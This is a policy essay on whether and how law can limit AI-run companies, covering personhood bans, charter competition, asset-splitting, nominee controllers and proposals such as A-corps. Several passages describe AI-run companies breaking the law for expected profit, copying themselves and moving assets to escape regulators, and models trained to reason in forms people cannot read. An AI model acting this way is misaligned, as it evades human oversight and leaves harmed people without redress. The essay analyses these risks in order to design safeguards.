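A lawyer who sells part of her firm to an outsider risks her career, a penalty an AI agent doesn't face. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), the main recent argument for limits, calls companies run entirely by software "machine corporations". According to Markovic's (2026) summary, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, such a company can break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a fraud would earn $1 million and carries a 20 percent chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so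 the fraud is profitable on average. Many human managers would still refuse to commit it because they might also go to prison.

A limit could still put a human's position at risk if the state banned owners who broke it from running companies, or suppliers who broke it from renting out agents. This would work for the laptop company, which has both an owner and a supplier, but not for a program that nobody admits to owning.

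Violations are hard to see because no public record shows who chose a company's purchases, whereas a share register shows who owns it. Even investigators with full access could struggle. Markovic reports that the reasoning logs of an AI-run company might fill millions or billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) count 12 states that have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. They say the four enacted laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons, which no court had done. The laws don't restrict delegation, which is how businesses give AI systems authority over assets.

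Delaware's proposed trial of AI-managed companies would be an exemption with an end date. But participants would have a reason to lobby for an extension, and the state would earn fees if it granted one. Delaware could cap the combined assets of the companies in the trial, much as Congress capped the growth of nonbank banks in 1987.

### Why limits might fail

A state that banned AI-run companies might only send them elsewhere. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that four aspects of company law make control by algorithms almost impossible to regulate:

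- Algorithms can already lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
- A company can quickly move to another state's or country's law.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they charter.
- States compete for registrations, so a strict state loses companies to a permissive one.

LoPucki expected this competition to end in no meaningful regulation, and also predicted that algorithms would do best in crime, where having no body to catch or imprison is the greatest advantage.

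The older restrictions suggest that a limit can survive charter competition when companies need federal permission to operate. That competition existed throughout their history, but it didn't help Virgin America, whose main shareholder was a Delaware company. The airline needed federal permission to fly no matter where its owners were registered, and officials traced the money behind them. States compete over the rules for a company's internal governance, but they can't grant the right to fly passengers or take insured deposits.

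A limit can therefore survive charter competition if it is attached to a licensed activity, but probably not if it is attached to the company's form. Most businesses, including buying and selling laptops, need no special licence, and LoPucki's forecast is most convincing for them.

The competition may also be slower than LoPucki expected. Delaware's draft would charge each AI-managed company $1,000 a year, so the state would need 20,000 of them to raise its $2 billion of company revenue by 1 percent. Quinn counts nearly 2.3 million businesses registered there. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous type of company in Argentina's bill would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. These are early drafts, though, and later competitors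 could drop the human requirements.

Shawn Bayern, who devised the technique of two companies that own each other, argues that one permissive American state can supply AI-run companies to all the others, because states normally treat a company formed in another state as valid. An AI-run company can also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. Bayern, as quoted by LoPucki, compared legal personhood to fire because "it can be granted by anyone who already has it".

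But a state that recognises a company doesn't have to let it do everything the company's home state allows. California and Colorado accept that Arizona's investor-owned law firms exist, but still forbid local lawyers to share fees with them. A state could recognise a Delaware company but require a human to control its business within the state. The state would need a reliable way to check that a human was in control, and Tennessee's new law doesn't provide one. It only defines "person".

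A newer problem, raised by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, is that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them, each with little money. Rules requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital then become ineffective, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

Suppose an owner runs 100 delivery robots through one company with $5 million, and every five years a robot causes an injury that costs $2 million. The company pays in full, which averages $400,000 a year. If the owner gives each robot its own company with $50,000, the victim can collect only $50,000, and the average cost falls to $10,000 a year. Delaware's proposed tax on the 99 extra companies would be $99,000 a year, so splitting the business would still save the owner $291,000 a year.

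The saving depends on having no human managers. If each company needed a part-time manager at $10,000 a year, the extra managers would cost $990,000 and splitting wouldn't pay. A requirement for human control might therefore do more to prevent splitting than a capital rule. It would work only if one person couldn't serve hundreds of companies. Arizona already has a similar limit, which lets a compliance lawyer serve no more than three law firms.

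Zucca also warns that many of these companies would run on the same AI model and could all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. If the risks are independent, about 100 companies cause harm each year, and an insurer could cover them all for a little over $10,000 each. If the risk comes from a defect in a shared model, there is no harm in most years, but about once a century all the companies fail together and cause $10 billion of harm. Insurance rules often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A shared defect that causes failures once in 300 years falls outside that standard, so the rule gives nobody a reason to prevent it.

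LoPucki proposes combining liability across all companies under common control and making developers pay for harm from defects in their models. Combining liability would keep a controller from limiting it by splitting assets among companies, but only if someone can identify which companies share a controller, and LoPucki doubts that governments can. A controller could also split assets to qualify for a small-company exemption, unless officials could add up the companies' assets in the same way.

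Hoel and Aguirre combine copying with charter competition. Markovic describes a scenario in which thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files lawsuits, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new corporations.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents AI-run companies as less worrying because governments can dissolve the companies they create. A state can dissolve a single company formed under its own laws, but that is less reassuring if an agent can form companies faster than officials can dissolve them. Ohio also can't dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands. But if that company sells to people in Ohio, it still has to collect their money, which may give the state some control over it.

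### Possible defenders and enforcers

Public opinion favours limits. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, 77 percent said people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The figures come from *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to keep humans in control of AI. The poll is weaker evidence of public support for limits on AI-run companies, because the owner of the laptop company could call her agent a tool under her control, and many of the 77 percent might agree.

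Religious conservatives are the most committed legislators on the issue. Alexander and Caviola report that many sponsors of the personhood bills give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Brakel notes that Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical this year that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences". Ehrett (2026) traces American personhood rights to beliefs about humans as created beings in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, but argues that present trends point to AI eventually having some legal status.

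In Bruce Yandle's terms, limits on AI asset authority have many Baptists (supporters with moral reasons) and few bootleggers (supporters who profit from the rule). Prohibition showed that moral support may not be enough to keep a rule that people find burdensome. Religious supporters may also care mostly about the symbolic question of whether to call a machine a person. A legislator who objects to that has no obvious reason to object to software that chooses which laptops to buy.

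Licensed professions are the most likely commercial defenders of such limits. Accountants, brokers and investment advisers would benefit from a rule that a licensed human must approve certain decisions about clients' money. The rule would closely resemble Rule 5.4, in that professional bodies would lobby for it and members who broke it would risk losing their licences. But firms that employ these professionals would save money by replacing them, so the defence might come mainly from employees, as it did with the pilots' unions. The rule would also cover only decisions made for clients, and nobody needs a licence to invest their own money.

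Banks have mixed interests. They would gain from a rule that kept AI-run companies out of banking, as Delaware's draft already does. But Morgan Stanley reportedly lets AI agents use its trading platforms, so it is unlikely to support a limit on that. Banks may matter more as enforcers of limits than as supporters. A company without a bank account has trouble paying wages and rent, and American banks already ask companies which human controls them.

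Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want to extend this kind of check through the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. If its standards required a human controller, banks in other countries could refuse companies from a jurisdiction that didn't require one. This would work something like the air treaties' nationality clause, since a permissive jurisdiction would risk its companies' access to foreign banks. It would also answer part of LoPucki's argument, because a company can change its registration in a day but still needs the same few payment networks.

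Registration offices could enforce a limit too, by refusing to register companies that don't name a human controller. Hoel and Aguirre also propose a national registry that gives every agent an identifier, like a licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor.

The obvious workaround is to pay someone to be the named human. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not yet worked out how to prevent this. A fine wouldn't deter a nominee who owns nothing, but the threat of prison might. Limiting how many companies one person could supervise would raise the price of nominees and make large networks easier to spot. Cryptocurrency is another workaround, but it is of limited use to a company that needs an office and employees.

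Some of what a limit is meant to achieve can be achieved without one. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. A customer of the laptop company could therefore sue it even if no human knew about the purchase that harmed him. The law doesn't ensure that the company can pay, which is why Zucca's point about thinly funded companies matters.

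### Arguments over whether limits should last

Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI systems would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. They want the law to require that an identifiable person truly controls each company and answers for its conduct. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that over the centuries companies have gained many of the rights of persons, such as the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that runs a company can use all of them.

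A related worry is that companies already try to use AI to gain rights and avoid duties. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of a 14-year-old user. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive, and that product-liability law didn't apply because the company was providing a service. The judge accepted neither argument at that stage. The case supports holding companies responsible, but it doesn't show that AI-run companies need a special ban, since ordinary courts dealt with it.

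The best objection to requiring human control is that a human may be unable to exercise it. The owner of the laptop company can't seriously review 3,000 purchases a week, and a larger company's agent might make millions. Making her responsible for all her agent's purchases would compensate victims, if she had the money, but might not change how the agent behaves. Hoel and Aguirre would ban AI reasoning that humans can't read and put more liability on developers who build opaque agents. This would help after something had gone wrong, but the owner still couldn't seriously review every purchase.

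Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who are promoting Delaware's plan, think attempts to prohibit AI-run businesses would fail. They argue that if the United States doesn't offer these businesses a supervised legal form, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court. They also argue that a recognised company gives victims someone to sue, and that testing such companies under supervision would produce evidence before the state writes permanent rules. The point about evidence is a good one, since a lack of data helped keep Tennessee's ban on outside ownership of law firms in place.

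Their argument about offshore activity is weaker. An operator who wants to avoid every court is unlikely to apply for a trial that requires signed records, minimum capital and inspections. The trial would attract companies that were willing to obey the law anyway. Victims can already sue an ordinary limited liability company, so the new form mainly adds legal recognition of the AI manager. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the new form would protect its owners from liability as intended, and asks why anyone would want to protect them.

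Another proposal would use company law to make AI agents easier to identify and punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would work as follows:

1. An identifiable human owns the A-corp and gives its unique digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can give other AI systems narrow permissions, such as authority to spend up to $500 on parts.
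3. Every contract, loan application or payment by the A-corp must carry the certificate. Without it, the act has no legal effect.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can trace the act to the company and its owner, and can take the company's assets.

The certificate would make some violations visible. A supplier that ships $30,000 of laptops wants a contract it can enforce, so it has a reason to check the certificate before shipping. Rival airlines did similar work when they examined Virgin America's application, but a supplier would do it routinely and with little effort. The proposal keeps the restriction on ownership, since humans must own every A-corp, but drops the restriction on control.

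Arbel and colleagues also want to influence the AI systems directly. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. Its managers should therefore avoid causing harm and share control only with systems that have the same goals. Over time, badly organised A-corps would lose their resources, and the survivors would act consistently enough for courts to deter them. Salib and Goldstein, two of these colleagues, had argued earlier in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer.

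The deterrent works only if the AI system loses something when the company does. A system that can copy itself to a new A-corp, or has already divided its business among 100 of them, is barely harmed by losing one. Competition would also favor A-corps that keep their resources, whether by obeying the law or by evading it well. Brakel adds that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system works like fining a person. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman finds neither the practical nor the moral reasons for AI personhood sufficient yet. The certificate doesn't depend on the theory of deterrence, so lawmakers could adopt it without the rest.

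Alexander and Caviola oppose broad bans on AI personhood for now. They think a limited legal status might one day help hold advanced AI agents accountable, and they note that laws are hard to repeal. If the danger is that AI systems accumulate wealth or political power, Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrow bans on AI voting, or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market.

A ban on AI access to bank accounts could be too weak or too strong. If it only stopped an AI system from being the named account holder, the laptop company could carry on as before. If it stopped agents from making payments, it would forbid a large and growing amount of ordinary business, and companies would fight it. A narrower ban might work if it covered only payments above a certain size, or accounts that no human can close.

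Waiting is also risky, as the growth of industrial loan companies after 1987 showed. AI agents are spreading through business much faster than those companies did. If a legislature waits for good evidence before limiting agents, many companies may by then be unable to operate without them. This risk is a stronger argument for an early rule on who must be able to take back control, which would burden owners little, than for a sweeping ban on personhood, which wouldn't affect companies that depend on agents.

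A program that writes a newsletter, sends it out and collects subscriptions could keep running after everyone had lost track of its owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), law professor Frank Fagan warns that people might hide their ownership of such programs to avoid tax. If two identical services each earn $1 million a year and only the one with a known owner pays tax at 21 percent, the other saves $210,000 and can undercut it.

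Fagan would make sure that someone always owns an AI system, rather than forbid AI systems to hold assets. If people can trace the system to a creator, it would generally belong to the creator. If they can't, and it runs on a server that one person uses, it would belong to that person. If they can't and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, it would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for programs that nobody wanted.

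A bounty for finding ownerless programs would give private investigators a reason to look for them, which few regulators have the staff to do. But it would also reward people for breaking into computer systems, and an intruder can't always tell whether a program has no owner or an undisclosed one. Secure hardware could also keep the finder out. And a finder would have little reason to claim a program that owes $2 million to people it has harmed if the debts came with it, so the bounty would have to cover them or the law would have to leave the victims unpaid.
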